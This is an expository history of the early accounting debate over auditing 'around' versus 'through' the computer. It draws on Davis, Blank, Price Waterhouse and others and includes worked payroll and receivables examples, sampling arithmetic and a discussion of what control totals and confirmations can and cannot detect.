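# Auditing around or through the computer: the early dispute and its parallel in AI assurance

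## What an audit must establish and what the computer changed

"Auditing around the computer" and "auditing through the computer" are two ways of examining the accounts of an organization that keeps its books on a computer. Auditors who work around the computer compare its input with its printed output. Those who work through it gather evidence about the program itself. Accountants began arguing over the choice in the mid-1950s, when businesses first moved their records onto computers, and continued into the 1970s. They called computerized record-keeping electronic data processing, or EDP.

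*Auditing & EDP* (Davis, 1968) dates the first commercially available computer to 1951 and the first business installation to 1954. Davis, a professor at the University of Minnesota, drafted the book with a task force of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA), the professional body of American auditors. The machines that became popular with businesses date only from the early 1960s, and over half of the computers in place in mid-1967 had been installed in the previous three years. Davis expected the number to double again in another three or four years. Estimates of the total differed by about 20%, depending on how small computer-like equipment was counted. Many auditors were only beginning to encounter computers when the book came out, so much of the early argument was probably about machines that the average auditor had never seen at a client.

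### What the auditor's opinion claims

An independent auditor examines a company's financial statements and gives an opinion on whether they fairly present its financial position and the results of its operations. The US General Accounting Office condensed the AICPA's rules of the period in its *Outline of Statements on Auditing Standards and Procedures* (1970), which it prepared to train its own staff. Under those rules, management is responsible for the statements and for keeping adequate accounts. The auditor states whether the figures conform to generally accepted accounting principles and whether the company applied those principles as it did the year before. Under the same rules, an ordinary examination should not be relied on to uncover embezzlement, and auditors are responsible for missing a fraud only where the failure clearly results from a breach of professional standards.

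The opinion is also a judgment on incomplete evidence. Auditors generally have to work with evidence that is, in GAO's wording, "persuasive rather than convincing", and the cost of obtaining it should be reasonable relative to its usefulness. They therefore sample. A company that sends out 200,000 invoices a year will not pay an outsider to check every one, so the auditor checks some and infers the condition of the rest. The number checked depends on materiality (whether an error would be large enough to matter) and on how likely errors are in that part of the accounts. The auditor must still look for errors, because an opinion based only on having noticed nothing suspicious falls short of the standard.

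Internal control, the client's own arrangements for preventing and catching errors and fraud, makes a modest sample defensible. Much of it involves dividing duties. Stringer (1970), in *Conceptual Aspects of Internal Control Evaluation*, calls two functions incompatible if they let one person both commit an irregularity and conceal it. A clerk who opens the mail and also keeps the customers' accounts could pocket a check and hide the gap in the ledger. If two clerks divide those duties, the theft needs an accomplice. Stringer, a partner in the accounting firm Haskins & Sells and a member of Davis's task force, argues that because control costs money, it should give reasonable rather than absolute assurance. He also acknowledges that collusion defeats divided duties, people get tired, and managers can get around procedures that bind everyone below them.

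Auditors therefore combined two kinds of test. A compliance test checks whether a control operated as the client described it. The auditor learns from interviews, manuals and flowcharts what is supposed to happen, then looks for evidence that it did happen and, as Stringer stresses, of who did it, such as initials on an invoice, a signature on a reconciliation or an approval stamp. A substantive test checks the amount itself. For example, the auditor writes to ask a customer whether it owes the balance in the books, or watches the client's staff count the stock in the warehouse. The AICPA had made writing to customers and observing stock counts standard in 1939, wherever they were practicable and reasonable and the sums were material.

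Tests of controls and direct tests of balances can partly replace each other. Auditors who find strong controls can confirm fewer balances, and those who find weak ones must confirm more or change when they do the work. But direct tests cannot fully replace judging controls, because they can miss what never reached the books. In Stringer's example, a cash count that agrees with the recorded balance does not show that the company recorded all the cash it received. To check that, the auditor has to judge the company's controls over receipts.

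### One sale in a manual system

Suppose a wholesaler ships goods worth $240 on credit to customer number 4107. A clerk looks up the price and writes an invoice. A second clerk enters the invoice in the sales journal, a list of sales in the order they occurred. A third posts the $240 to the customer's page in the receivables ledger and notes the journal page beside it. At the end of the month, the journal's total goes to the general ledger, which has one summary account for everything customers owe. The balance of that account goes into the financial statements.

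These papers make up the audit trail. An auditor can start from the receivables figure in the general ledger and follow the references back to the journal and then the invoice, or start with the invoice and work forward. Davis thought "management trail" was a better name, since companies use it far more than their auditors do. For example, they use it to find a copy of the invoice when a customer disputes a bill, or to explain an entertainment charge to a division manager. Companies therefore had their own reasons to preserve the trail when they bought computers.

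Anyone could read these records without a machine, and an auditor could stand in the office and watch the clerks at work.

### The same sale in a batch run

The typical business computer of the 1960s processed transactions in batches. Staff saved up transactions of one type, perhaps for a day, then processed them together in a series of runs, each a single job with its own program. Davis describes a receivables system that used magnetic tape and had ten runs. The $240 sale would have passed through it as follows.

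Clerks first add up the invoices in the batch by hand to get a control total, which is later compared with the computer's sum. A keypunch operator then punches each invoice into a card as a pattern of holes. A different operator keys the same data again on a verifier, which compares the keystrokes with the holes and notches the edge of the card if the two match.

Besides the money total, the clerks may count the documents and take a hash total, which adds figures whose sum has no business meaning, such as customer numbers. Suppose the batch holds three invoices: $240.00 for customer 4107, $75.50 for customer 2250 and $1,310.00 for customer 3981. The totals would respond to mistakes like this:

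| What reaches the computer | Record count | Dollar total | Hash total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct batch | 3 | $1,625.50 | 10,338 |
| The $75.50 card goes missing | 2 | $1,550.00 | 8,088 |
| The $240 card carries customer number 4170 | 3 | $1,625.50 | 10,401 |
| The $240.00 and $75.50 amounts change places | 3 | $1,625.50 | 10,338 |

Of the three figures, only the hash total exposes the wrong customer number. None of them reveals the exchanged amounts, which would leave two customers with wrong bills even though the company's total was correct.

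In the first run, the computer copies the cards to magnetic tape, adds up the batch again and compares the total with the clerks' figure. If the two totals differ, the batch goes onto a report and its invoices stay out of the accounts until someone corrects the batch. The next run sorts the transactions by customer number. Another run checks each transaction for missing or impossible data and prints the rejects on an error listing. A clerk must then research and re-enter them. Payments from customers go through three similar runs of their own.

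The computer then updates the master file, its counterpart of the ledger, which is a tape with one record for each customer in numerical order. Because a tape drive reads from one end of the reel to the other, the transactions had to be sorted into the same order so that the computer reads each customer's record only once. It reads the old master file alongside the transactions. When it comes to customer 4107, whose balance was $310, it adds $240 and writes a record of $550 onto a fresh tape, the new master file. It copies the records of customers without transactions unchanged. An invoice for a customer with no record on the file goes to the error listing.

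The update has its own control, a check on totals. If the old master file adds up to $84,300.00, the invoices to $1,625.50 and the day's payments to $900.00, the new file must add up to $85,025.50. The computer prints these totals, and in Davis's example a control clerk compares them with a record kept by hand. The run also leaves the old tape intact, so operators can repeat the run if they damage the new one.

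The last runs print a register of every posting, the customers' monthly statements, and a list of all balances by age from which an auditor can choose customers to write to. Each line of the register carries a processing date and a batch number, and the company files its invoices in the same order, so an auditor can still find the invoice for the $240.

### Where the audit trail can break

That register exists because the system's designer provided for it; the update itself produces no journal. Davis considered a list of transactions simple and cheap to prepare in a batch system, but somebody had to ask for one. He reprints a 1964 notice in which the US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) warned taxpayers that tracing a transaction might be impossible unless the designer had built in an audit trail. The IRS would accept a system that did not print each transaction as it occurred if the company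 could reconstruct the transaction later.

A master file may also keep a balance without its history. The old ledger page showed each invoice and payment that led to the $550, but the tape record may hold only the balance. To explain it, the auditor has to search the transaction lists for every day on which the account might have changed. When a computer updates a disk file, it writes the new record over the old one, so the previous balance is lost unless the company made a copy.

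An auditor also cannot read a tape or disk by looking at it. Printing the contents takes a program, and if the client's staff supply both the file and the program, the auditor depends on the system being audited. The same concern appears in *AU Section 319*, a much later standard from the PCAOB, the US regulator of company auditors. Under that standard, substantive tests alone give significantly less assurance where the evidence of processing exists only in electronic form.

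The computer also changed who does the checking, which is harder to see than a missing journal. In the manual office, several people handled the sale, and each might notice something odd. Davis gives the example of a junior clerk who reacts when a shipment doesn't match the price list. A program reacts only if the programmer foresaw the mismatch. Otherwise it may bill the customer $0 and post a "no charge" invoice to the accounts. A program can, however, apply more tests than a clerk would, and apply them to every transaction. But a mistake in the program recurs whenever the same conditions do, while a clerk's mistakes would be scattered.

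With fewer people, duties are also less divided. Davis describes a programmer at a company that processed a bank's accounts, who sometimes operated the computer as well. He changed the program that listed overdrawn accounts so that it would skip his own, and then overdrew it. The fraud was discovered only because the computer broke down and the staff had to prepare the list by hand. An auditor who traced entries from the printed list back to the accounts would have found every one correct. Finding the missing entry would have required starting from the accounts and checking them against the list.

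Davis thought that writers on auditing had frequently exaggerated the loss of the audit trail, and reported that most systems still produced enough paper for a fairly conventional audit. He also counted five places where a company could control its processing: the preparation of source documents, their conversion to cards or tape, the computer run, the distribution of output, and people's use of it. Only the run involved checks inside a program, so in an ordinary batch system an auditor could still see much of the control. Auditors could see less of it as companies printed less and let one transaction update several files at once.

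### Around, through and with the computer

Auditing around the computer means checking printed output against source documents and inferring from the match that the program worked. The auditor treats the program as a black box, a system judged only by what goes in and what comes out. For the $240 sale, the auditor takes the invoice, finds the posting on the register and checks whether the customer, amount and date agree. The auditor can still examine the controls around the computer, such as the clerks' batch totals and the error listings, but does not test the program.

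Auditing through the computer means obtaining evidence about the program itself. An auditor can invent transactions whose correct results are known in advance and run them through the client's program. This method is called the test deck, after the deck of punched cards. The auditor can also reprocess the client's real data under their own control and compare the results, or read the program's code.

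Auditing with the computer means using the auditor's own software to read and analyze the client's machine-readable files. The software can add up every balance on the receivables tape, pick out customers over their credit limits, or select a sample of customers and print letters asking them to confirm what they owe. The results are evidence about the records, which can add up correctly even when a faulty program has charged the wrong prices.

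Writers of the period used "through" for methods that differ greatly. With a test deck, the auditor chooses the input but still judges the program by its output, without reading the code. Reading the code requires someone who understands programming, but it can reveal an instruction that no test transaction triggered. Two authors who recommended auditing through the computer might therefore have meant very different amounts of work. Davis avoided both "around" and "through" as misleading.

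## 1954 to 1960: auditors meet the first business computers

Accountants began writing about auditing computers before most of them had a client who owned one. In July 1954, the year of the first business installation in the United States, Joseph Pelej asked in *The Journal of Accountancy* how electronics would affect the auditor's work. Sulcas, who reviewed the early articles in a University of Cape Town thesis of about 1974, reports that Pelej expected an adequate audit trail to always exist, the principles of internal control to stay the same, and auditors to get used to the new systems after some initial annoyance. In October 1954 the American Institute of Accountants (now the AICPA) held a session on the subject at its annual meeting and published the *Proceedings of the technical session on Accounting by electronics* (1954).

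### Why existing methods seemed good enough

Virgil Blank, a partner in the San Francisco office of Haskins & Sells, gave a fuller defense of existing methods in a talk to internal auditors in San Diego in May 1956. *Electronics and the Internal Auditor* (Blank, 1956) drew on recent case studies of companies that used medium- and large-scale computers for business. Each company had moved already mechanized accounting work onto the new machine and kept its source documents, journals, ledgers and detailed lists of transactions. Auditors could therefore trace a sale through the records as before, and they faced nothing fundamentally different from the punched-card systems they knew, the earlier office machines that sorted cards and printed totals from them.

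Blank did not say how many companies he had studied. He thought the oldest systems were little more than a year old, so his evidence came from companies' first attempts, when they had the most reason to copy methods that already worked.

A. B. Toan Jr. had spoken on the same subject a month earlier, to a conference of electric and gas utility accountants in New York. *A Study of Effects of Mechanical Devices in Accounting on Auditing* (Wacek, 1959), a master's thesis from Kansas State Teachers College, cites Toan's talk for the view that mechanization leaves much of the auditor's work unchanged. Wacek explains that however a company keeps its books, the auditor still has to inspect its assets and confirm balances with outsiders, and neither task involves the client's program.

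Most auditors also had no program to examine. Wacek sent questionnaires to 132 accounting firms in Kansas and got 57 usable replies. Twelve of those 57 firms had only clients who kept their books by hand. Only one firm had any clients with electronic equipment, and it had two such clients. An auditor in Kansas in 1959 could ignore computer programs without taking a view on whether auditors should test them.

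### The records Blank expected to lose

Blank's defense applied to the systems companies had installed so far. He told the same audience that computer designers had two ideas that would invalidate it.

One was "write-it-once" data entry. A clerk would record a transaction by hand only when it first occurred, on a machine that also produced a tape of the details. Every later use of the data would draw on that tape, so clerks would no longer copy figures from one document to the next. This would end copying errors and lost papers, but many of the intermediate documents that auditors used to trace transactions would disappear too.

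The other was management by exception, under which the computer would print only what a manager needed to act on. A warehouse report, for example, would list only the items that needed reordering. Blank agreed that this sounded reasonable, but he saw it as a drastic departure from relying on complete, visible records. He expected companies to be slow to give those records up, and auditors to have plenty of time to revise their methods.

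Blank did not think auditors had that time with internal control. In most cases a computer would make the usual division of duties unworkable, and a company would have to put controls into its program instead. He asked whether auditors would be competent to judge such controls. They would need to know which checks the program contained, how an operator could change data from the console, who had access to intermediate results that were not visible, and how reliable the equipment was.

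In his talk, he also identified a weakness in relying on printed totals. A punched-card printer added up the figures as it printed them. A computer's printout of a tape could look the same, but the printer only copied a total already on the tape, and the accuracy of that total depended entirely on what had happened inside the central processor.

Blank wanted auditors to find out how someone might alter a program while it was running or stored on tape or cards between runs. They should test its controls periodically for changes. The computer should print every entry an operator made at the console, and the company should keep the printout. He also proposed running "specially constructed test routines" and brief tests on imitation data whose correct results the auditor had worked out beforehand. These would at least show that the computer was using the right formula. If auditors also took charge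 of certain reports as they came off the printer, they would not need to add up the columns again.

In the same talk, Blank held that existing methods were still valid and recommended testing the program. These positions are consistent because he tied the first to systems that still produced the old records. For systems that kept fewer records, he would accept less evidence. He thought auditors could check selected current items from the documents and tapes still available, and do less testing of older items that were hard to reconstruct. Companies usually kept tapes of processed transactions for a few cycles before reusing them, so an auditor could ask for a printout of the last two or three cycles.

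### What changed when computers posted each sale as it arrived

Some computers soon made Blank's predictions more pressing. IBM asked the accounting firm Price Waterhouse to survey early users of the 305 RAMAC, a small to medium-sized computer that held five million characters on magnetic disks. IBM published Price Waterhouse's findings as a booklet, *In-Line Electronic Accounting, Internal Control and Audit Trail*. The booklet is undated, but Wacek cites it, so it existed by August 1959.

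RAMAC could do what Price Waterhouse called in-line accounting, which meant processing transactions in the order they occurred, against records that were always in its memory. The $240 sale to customer 4107, which took several runs on the batch system, could go through in one uninterrupted operation. The computer would find the customer's record on disk, check the stock, look up the price and print the invoice. It would reduce the stock record and compare the customer's new balance with the credit limit. If the customer was within the limit, it would write $550 over the old balance of $310. Otherwise it would leave the balance alone and mark the invoice for the credit department to review. The only paper the company had to produce was the invoice.

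This removed several things that auditors relied on. No clerk reviewed the sale between steps. The previous balance was gone. The original documents might be kept in the order they arrived, which made any one of them hard to find. A company that needed up-to-date records might also be unwilling to hold transactions back while someone added up a control total.

Price Waterhouse recommended separating duties by stage. Different people should start a transaction, process it and review the results, even though a single computer now did the work of several clerks. For control totals, a company could use figures its departments already kept, such as the day's cash deposits or the serial numbers on its forms. If it could calculate totals only after processing, it should guard the input documents until the totals were complete.

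These measures might not protect the program. Tape-based computers kept idle programs on reels or cards, away from the machine. RAMAC could keep them in memory while another program was running, which gave people more opportunity to change them, by accident or on purpose.

Price Waterhouse recommended four checks on programs:

- Test each program thoroughly before using it, and test every later change as well.
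- Have supervisors or the audit group keep an approved copy and compare it with the one in use.
- Process simulated data, including transactions designed to break the program's rules.
- Review the console typewriter's record of what the operator did.

All four depended on supervisors who understood the programs and did not run the machine themselves. Price Waterhouse meant most of this for the company's own control, but at the end of the booklet it listed simulated data again, as a way for an outside auditor to test the program. It also suggested having the computer add up balances, prepare confirmation letters, and compare stock counts with the recorded quantities. Price Waterhouse had not seen anyone use these techniques, but thought them feasible and economical.

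The booklet also dealt at length with keeping an audit trail. The most direct way was to have RAMAC punch a card for every transaction, which staff could file by account. But punching was slow compared with processing, and the company would have to maintain a second set of files. Price Waterhouse still considered it worthwhile where the ordinary input and output did not supply the same information, at least until experience had proved the system and its programs. A less laborious method was to store the reference number of a customer's latest transaction and print it on the next one, so that an auditor could trace the customer's transactions backward. If the computer looked up prices in a table, the company should keep a dated list of price changes, because without one an auditor might be unable to tell whether an old invoice was right.

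IBM had an obvious interest in hearing that auditors could cope with its computer, and Price Waterhouse concluded that advance planning could solve the problems. Price Waterhouse did not say how many users it had surveyed, and it said experience with in-line systems was limited. The booklet is good evidence of what a large accounting firm recommended by 1959, but weaker evidence that the recommendations worked.

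### How much of the program an auditor needed to understand

The case for examining the program predates both Blank's talk and the RAMAC survey. Toan made it in *The Journal of Accountancy* in May 1955. According to Sulcas, Toan's article covered the checks that computer makers built into their equipment, the examination of program flowcharts, and the use of test data to compare a program's results with predetermined answers. Sulcas adds that S. J. Broad set out similar criteria that November. Sulcas was writing in 1974, however, and may have read the methods of his own time into Toan's article. Wacek, writing only four years after the article appeared, takes from it the narrower point that the manufacturer was responsible for the machine's accuracy, but auditors should not rely on the manufacturer alone.

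Toan also worried less than Blank about losing the division of duties. As Wacek summarizes him, the least important duties would probably disappear first, so having fewer people would not necessarily weaken control.

Blank thought that an auditor who did not understand a computer's circuits probably could not form an opinion of its reliability. He advised auditors to take the manufacturers' programming courses. He thought technical meetings were of little use to beginners because the speakers usually skipped the fundamentals.

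Price Waterhouse took a more relaxed view of the equipment in *The Auditor Encounters Electronic Data Processing*, another booklet that IBM published by August 1959. Wacek cites its advice that a technician should appraise the manufacturer's built-in checks. The auditor needed only to ask whether anyone had disabled them and could otherwise assume that the machine was accurate. This advice covered the equipment but not the programs, which could be faulty even if the machine ran them accurately.

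Wacek reports that J. W. Margetts, writing in the British journal *The Accountant* in September 1958, held that auditors did not yet need to be able to read a program or verify it in detail. They did need to know how a program was put together and what checks it could contain, and they could prove its accuracy by other means. Margetts also wanted the auditor to visit at least twice before a new system started work, once while the client was planning the program and again when the programmers had finished, in case their changes had weakened the controls.

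Internal auditors worked for one company and dealt with one set of machines, and Blank thought they were better placed than anyone else to evaluate controls inside a computer. He wanted them to attend the designers' meetings, suggest controls, and watch the new system run alongside the old one. An outside auditor had many clients and often heard about a new system only after the client had installed it.

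British computer users also distinguished internal from external audit. T. R. Thompson, who worked for LEO, the computer group of the catering company J. Lyons, wrote *Problems of Auditing Computing Data* (1959) as notes for a lecture at the British Computer Society's Cambridge conference in June 1959. Copies for LEO's programming team followed in July. In April 1960, *The Computer Journal* (1960) carried two articles under the same title, one on internal audit and one on the external auditor. Thompson (1960) wrote the first, subtitled "Internal Audit Practice and External Audit Theory", which suggests that company auditors had experience to report while outside auditors were still working out what to do.

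### The origin of the two phrases

It is uncertain who coined "around the computer" and "through the computer". Blank and Price Waterhouse described methods of both kinds but used neither phrase. The nearest early wording is in Wacek's thesis of August 1959, which describes two views that people often expressed. The first was that auditors would have nothing to change because they could conduct audits "around the machines". The second was that computers would have drastic effects and many accountants would need elaborate training. Wacek considered both exaggerated. Her source was a May 1958 article by C. R. Jauchem, but she was paraphrasing, so the words may be hers. "Through the computer" has no equally early example in this literature. By the late 1950s, accountants probably had an expression for auditing without examining the computer, and they already used it for a position that some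 of them thought too simple.

Toan apparently proposed testing programs in 1955, Blank did so in 1956, and Price Waterhouse had done so by 1959. The common account, in which the whole profession audited around the computer until the mid-1960s, is therefore wrong about what accountants recommended. The subject also came before AICPA members in October 1959, when Toan addressed the annual meeting on *Significant developments bearing on the role of the auditor* in electronic data processing (1959).

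The common account may be close to the truth about what auditors did in practice. Price Waterhouse had not seen auditors run simulated data on in-line systems, though it did not report on what they did with larger tape computers. In Wacek's survey, 11 of 16 firms said they used test decks, which contained invented transactions. Only one firm in the survey had clients with computers, so nearly all of that testing must have been on punched-card equipment, and some auditors knew the method before they had a computer to try it on. The firms usually used test decks when a client installed a new machine and had no other records to check, and they pointed out that a test deck proved accuracy only at the time of the test.

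Training also came late. Three of the Kansas firms required their auditors to train in electronic systems. Sulcas notes that none of the 22 papers at a London business computer symposium in late 1958 dealt directly with the accounting profession, and that the first reported computer course specifically for qualified accountants took place in England in January 1964.

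## Auditing around the computer: checking printed output against input

An auditor with no training in computers could still audit a computerized payroll if the company printed enough of it. Davis explained how to do this properly in a chapter of his 1968 book. He expected the auditor to find out who can change a pay rate, who compares the batch totals, and what happens to records that the program rejects, but not to test the program itself. A careless auditor might ask nothing about the computer and treat the printouts as if clerks had written them.

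As in a manual audit, the auditor tests the company's controls and then the records. The auditor has to check the records against evidence independent of the program, such as source documents and replies from outsiders.

### Inferring what the program did

An auditor who treats the program as a black box takes a readable input, such as a signed time sheet, works out by hand what the result should be, and compares it with the printout. If the two agree, the program got that record right, whatever steps it took. Auditors used the match as evidence about the program as well as the record. William Mair, an audit manager at the accounting firm Touche Ross, listed auditing around the computer first among five ways to verify programs, ahead of reading the code and running test decks.

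The auditor then has to generalize from the few records checked to the thousands left unchecked. The computer's consistency helps, because a program that calculates one hourly employee's overtime correctly will do the same for the next, as long as nobody changes the program and both records pass through the same instructions. But an auditor who has not seen the program cannot be sure which records pass through the same instructions. Two employees who look alike on paper may differ in some detail that makes the program process their records differently.

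One advantage of this method is that the printouts come from the actual payroll runs, so the auditor does not have to prove that the program being examined was the one in use.

### One week's payroll

Davis's first case study is a magnetic-tape payroll system with eleven runs. The runs below are his, but all the figures are invented. Suppose a company pays 500 employees every week, and employee number 318 worked 44 hours at $3.00 an hour, with time and a half after 40 hours.

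The foreman approves the time sheet. A clerk puts it in a batch with 24 others and adds up the hours, which come to 1,036. Operators then punch the time sheets into cards and verify them. Totaling the hours in a batch was already normal practice with punched-card machines. *Principles of Punched Card Data Processing* (Van Ness, 1962) describes payroll clock cards going to the data processing department with adding-machine tapes attached, showing total straight-time, overtime and double-time hours.

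Run 1 copies the cards to magnetic tape, lists every transaction, and compares the number of records and the total hours with the clerk's totals. Run 2 sorts the records by employee number within each department. Run 3 looks for missing or invalid data. Suppose it finds a card for 38 hours with a work code that does not exist. It prints the card on an error report and leaves it out of the payroll, so 24 records and 998 hours remain.

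Run 4 calculates the pay. It finds employee 318 on the master file and works out $120.00 for the first 40 hours and $18.00 for the other four, or $138.00 gross. It subtracts $15.20 for income tax, $5.52 for social security (at an invented rate of 4%) and $2.50 for hospital insurance, which leaves $114.78. It adds the week's figures to the employee's totals for the year, writes the new master file, and prints a line on the payroll register. If an employee has no record on the master file, the error appears at the end of the register.

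Run 5 prints the paychecks and earnings statements. A copy of the statements serves as the check register, and the company keeps another copy on tape to match against the checks when they come back from the bank. The employee whose card had the bad work code gets a manually prepared check, and a clerk enters the correction with the next payroll.

The batch's totals would look like this:

| Stage | Records | Hours | Net pay |
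|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's totals | 25 | 1,036 | not yet known |
| Run 1: cards copied to tape | 25 | 1,036 | not yet known |
| Run 3: one record rejected | 24 | 998 | not yet known |
| Run 4: pay calculated | 24 | 998 | $2,590.40 |
| Run 5: paychecks printed | 24 | not needed | $2,590.40 |

The other six runs use the same data or maintain it. Runs 6 and 7 charge the hours and wages to the right accounts and print a labor report. Runs 8 and 9 enter changes to pay rates, departments and deductions, and list what each record contained before and after the change. Runs 10 and 11 print lists of employees with their pay rates, along with tax returns and other reports.

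### The auditor's steps

Payroll controls are mainly meant to ensure that the right employees receive the right amounts. The auditor checks the employees first. The computer can print a list of everyone on the master file with their rates of pay, and the auditor picks names from it and looks for their employment records. The auditor also compares the change listing from run 9 with the personnel department's record of people who have left, to check that none of them are still on the payroll.

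To test the calculations, the auditor selects employees from the payroll register. Davis wanted some from every class that has its own calculation routine, such as hourly, salaried and commission employees. For employee 318, the auditor would:

- compare the name and job with the employment authorization, and the $3.00 rate with the wage authorization or union contract;
- check the 44 hours against the time sheet and look for the foreman's approval;
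- look up the $15.20 in the income tax tables, using the exemptions the employee claimed, and recalculate the $5.52;
- find the form on which the employee agreed to the $2.50 deduction;
- work out the gross and net pay by hand and compare the $114.78 with the paycheck;
- check that the labor report charges the 44 hours to the right account.

The auditor also reconciles totals. The batch lost one record and 38 hours between runs 1 and 4, so the error report should list one rejected card for 38 hours. The auditor can then look for the manually prepared check and for the correction in the next payroll. For the entire payroll, the register's total should match the total of the checks drawn, and the taxes withheld should match what the company sent to the tax agencies.

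After these tests, the auditor has some reason to trust the register and can use it for the rest of the audit. The auditor adds up its columns, compares total pay from one period to the next, and looks for unusual adjustments and for checks made out to people who are not employees. The auditor also examines the cashed checks, including their endorsements, and compares total pay with the labor costs in the accounts.

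The same approach was still standard several years later. The AICPA's *Audits of service-center-produced records* (1980), a guide first published in 1974, applies it to a group of grocery stores whose payroll went to a service center, an outside company that processed data for its customers. The auditor in this example performs nearly the same tests as Davis's. The guide also describes unsatisfactory control at each stage: no batch totals, no list of the transactions processed, no error listings, or a payroll register that nobody reviews. Most of these failures would also leave the auditor without a document to check. Poor controls therefore make a company both riskier and harder to audit in this way.

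### What the error listing proves

The company's error listing is also evidence about a program that the auditor has never seen. In the payroll above, someone submitted an invalid work code and the program rejected it, so the program must contain a check on work codes, and the check was working that week. An auditor could compile a list of such checks by reading a year's error listings.

The listing is much less informative about checks that the program lacks. If no entry ever concerns excessive hours, the program may reject claims of more than 80 hours a week but never have received one, or it may accept any number of hours. The printouts would look the same in both cases.

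An auditor could still discover the missing check from its consequences. If the auditor found that the company had paid someone for 440 hours instead of 44, Davis advised going back to the error listing. If the listing showed no rejections of this type, some control was probably missing. But this method works only after someone has made such a mistake and the auditor has found it.

Correct output has a similar limitation. A program might pay time and a half after 40 hours but mistakenly return to the ordinary rate after 60. It would still pay employee 318 the correct $138.00, and the auditor could recalculate the pay of any number of people who worked 44 hours without finding the fault.

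Davis also wanted auditors to trace in both directions, because tracing back from a report cannot reveal what is missing from it, such as the bank programmer's overdraft. Error listings can help auditors find missing items too. In his second case study, on accounts receivable, Davis warned that a customer's lost payment might still be on an error listing because nobody had corrected the error.

### How many records the auditor would have to trace

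A sample is more likely to reveal a program error that affects more records. If the error affects a share *p* of records, a record chosen at random is unaffected with probability 1 − *p*, so the probability that all *n* records in a sample are unaffected is (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose the social security deduction stops once an employee has earned $7,500 in the year, and the program mishandles only the week in which the employee reaches that limit. Someone who has earned $7,450 and now earns another $180 should pay the 4% tax on $50, which is $2.00. The program instead taxes the whole $180 and deducts $7.20. If 52 of the 500 employees reach the limit, the error affects 52 of the company's 26,000 paychecks that year, or 0.2%. An auditor who traces 60 paychecks chosen at random would have about an 89% chance (0.998^60) of missing the error.

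To have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong paycheck, the auditor needs a sample of *n* paychecks, with *n* large enough that 0.998^*n* is at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* = log(0.05) / log(0.998), or about 1,500 paychecks.

The same formula applies to any search for rare defects. The US Food Safety and Inspection Service uses it to calculate how many samples it needs to detect a violation. The sample sizes below, except the one for 0.2%, come from its *Number of Samples Required to Detect Violations with Predefined Probabilities* (2020).

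| Share of records affected | Chance that 60 records miss the error | Records needed for a 95% chance of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 55% | 300 |
| 0.5% | 74% | 598 |
| 0.2% | 89% | about 1,500 |
| 0.1% | 94% | 2,995 |

Sixty records are therefore enough to find an error that affects one paycheck in twenty, but not one that affects one in five hundred. If all 60 are correct, the auditor can say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 5% of the paychecks are wrong. For this company, 5% would be 1,300 paychecks a year.

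Auditors in the 1960s knew this arithmetic as discovery sampling. Ijiri and Kaplan (1969), in *The Four Roles of Sampling in Auditing*, define it as a test in which the auditor accepts a set of records only if the sample contains no defective items. The AICPA, the accountants' professional body, devoted a volume to it, *Auditor's Approach to Statistical Sampling, Volume 4. Discovery Sampling* (1968), published the same year as Davis's book.

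An auditor could reasonably reply that such a rare error is not material. If each of the 52 employees loses about $5, the company has withheld about $260 too much over the year, which would not change anyone's view of its financial statements. The reply is weaker if the affected records involve large amounts, so auditors deliberately checked high-value items. According to Ijiri and Kaplan, an auditor who checks 100 of 10,000 inventory items feels safer if those 100 make up 50% of the total value than if they make up 1%.

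Auditors also had a better way to find errors than choosing records at random. Ijiri and Kaplan observed that good auditors look where mistakes are likely: at transactions near the end of a month or year, newly added items, unusually large or small accounts, and negative balances. They thought a sample that found errors only as often as errors occurred in the records was poor by this standard, because someone with no auditing skill could do as well. In the payroll example, an auditor who thought to check the weeks when employees reached the limit would need only one paycheck to find the fault.

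This makes the choice of records more important than their number, but choosing well requires some knowledge of what the program does. The limit on the tax is public, so an auditor might think of testing it without having seen the program. No company or government rule calls for the mistaken return to the ordinary rate after 60 hours, so the auditor would have no particular reason to look there. Davis's advice to sample from every calculation routine has the same problem. The auditor can find out that hourly and salaried employees have separate routines, but probably not every exception within each routine.

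Joseph DiGiorgio, a member of the committee behind the AICPA's service-center guide, wanted it to say more about this and agreed to its publication only with a written qualification. He was concerned that auditors would rely too much on a program after testing some of its output, because those tests might not cover everything important the program did. He thought auditors' tests should cover every significant decision rule, whether they relied on tests of transactions or on controls in the program, and that tests of controls should show that each of those rules worked as intended. Because a program repeats its mistakes, he also thought an auditor who found a weakness should work out its cumulative effect on all similar transactions.

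DiGiorgio did not rule out testing by output. But an auditor who worked entirely around the computer would have difficulty meeting his standard, since it is hard to know that a sample covers every significant rule without a list of the rules. The client's documentation might include such a list, if it was complete and up to date.

### What totals and confirmations add

The sampling calculation covers only the records the auditor traces. Davis's method also relied on the company's own controls, which could catch many errors even if the program lacked a check it should have had.

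Control totals cover every record in a batch. If a program dropped one record in 500, a sample of 60 would probably miss the error, but the record count would be wrong in the first batch affected. The auditor would then need to check that clerks actually compared the totals and investigated any differences.

Totals work best when someone has calculated the correct figure without the program. In the receivables system, the clerks had the dollar total of the invoices and could use it to detect a change in the amount posted. In the payroll system, the clerks knew only the number of records and the hours. The dollar total came from run 4, and run 5 checked that the paychecks added up to the same amount. If run 4 took too much social security tax, both runs would produce the same wrong total. An auditor might still notice a widespread error by comparing payroll totals between periods, but an error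 that affected 52 paychecks a year would be too small to stand out.

With confirmations, the auditor asks people outside the company to check its records. A customer who received someone else's charge can report it even when the company's totals are correct. The auditor uses the printed registers to investigate disagreements and unanswered letters. Touche Ross' *Computer Controls and Audit* (1973), a summary of the firm's staff manual, described confirmation as strong assurance that a company was maintaining a file accurately. The manual classed confirmation as a way to verify results and auditing around the computer as a way to verify processing.

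Confirming one balance can also check many transactions. Suppose the auditor writes to 60 customers, each with 25 unpaid invoices, and the program has priced one invoice in 500 wrongly. The 60 balances contain 1,500 invoices, so if the mistakes are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is wrong is about 95%. This is the best case, because it assumes that every customer checks every invoice and replies. Customers may be less eager to report a mistake in their favor. Program errors also often cluster. If the program gives the wrong discount to one customer in 500 and bills everyone else correctly, the auditor is back to an 89% chance that none of the 60 customers is affected.

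Confirmations and control totals therefore reduce the risk estimated from sampling, by an amount that depends on the type of error. They are good at finding lost records and wrong bills, but less useful for finding a rare mistake in a calculation that nobody outside the program has reason to repeat.

### The systems that suited the method

Davis recommended this approach for batch systems with detailed audit trails, in which most runs produced a printout. The processing also had to be simple enough for an auditor to work out the correct result with an adding machine.

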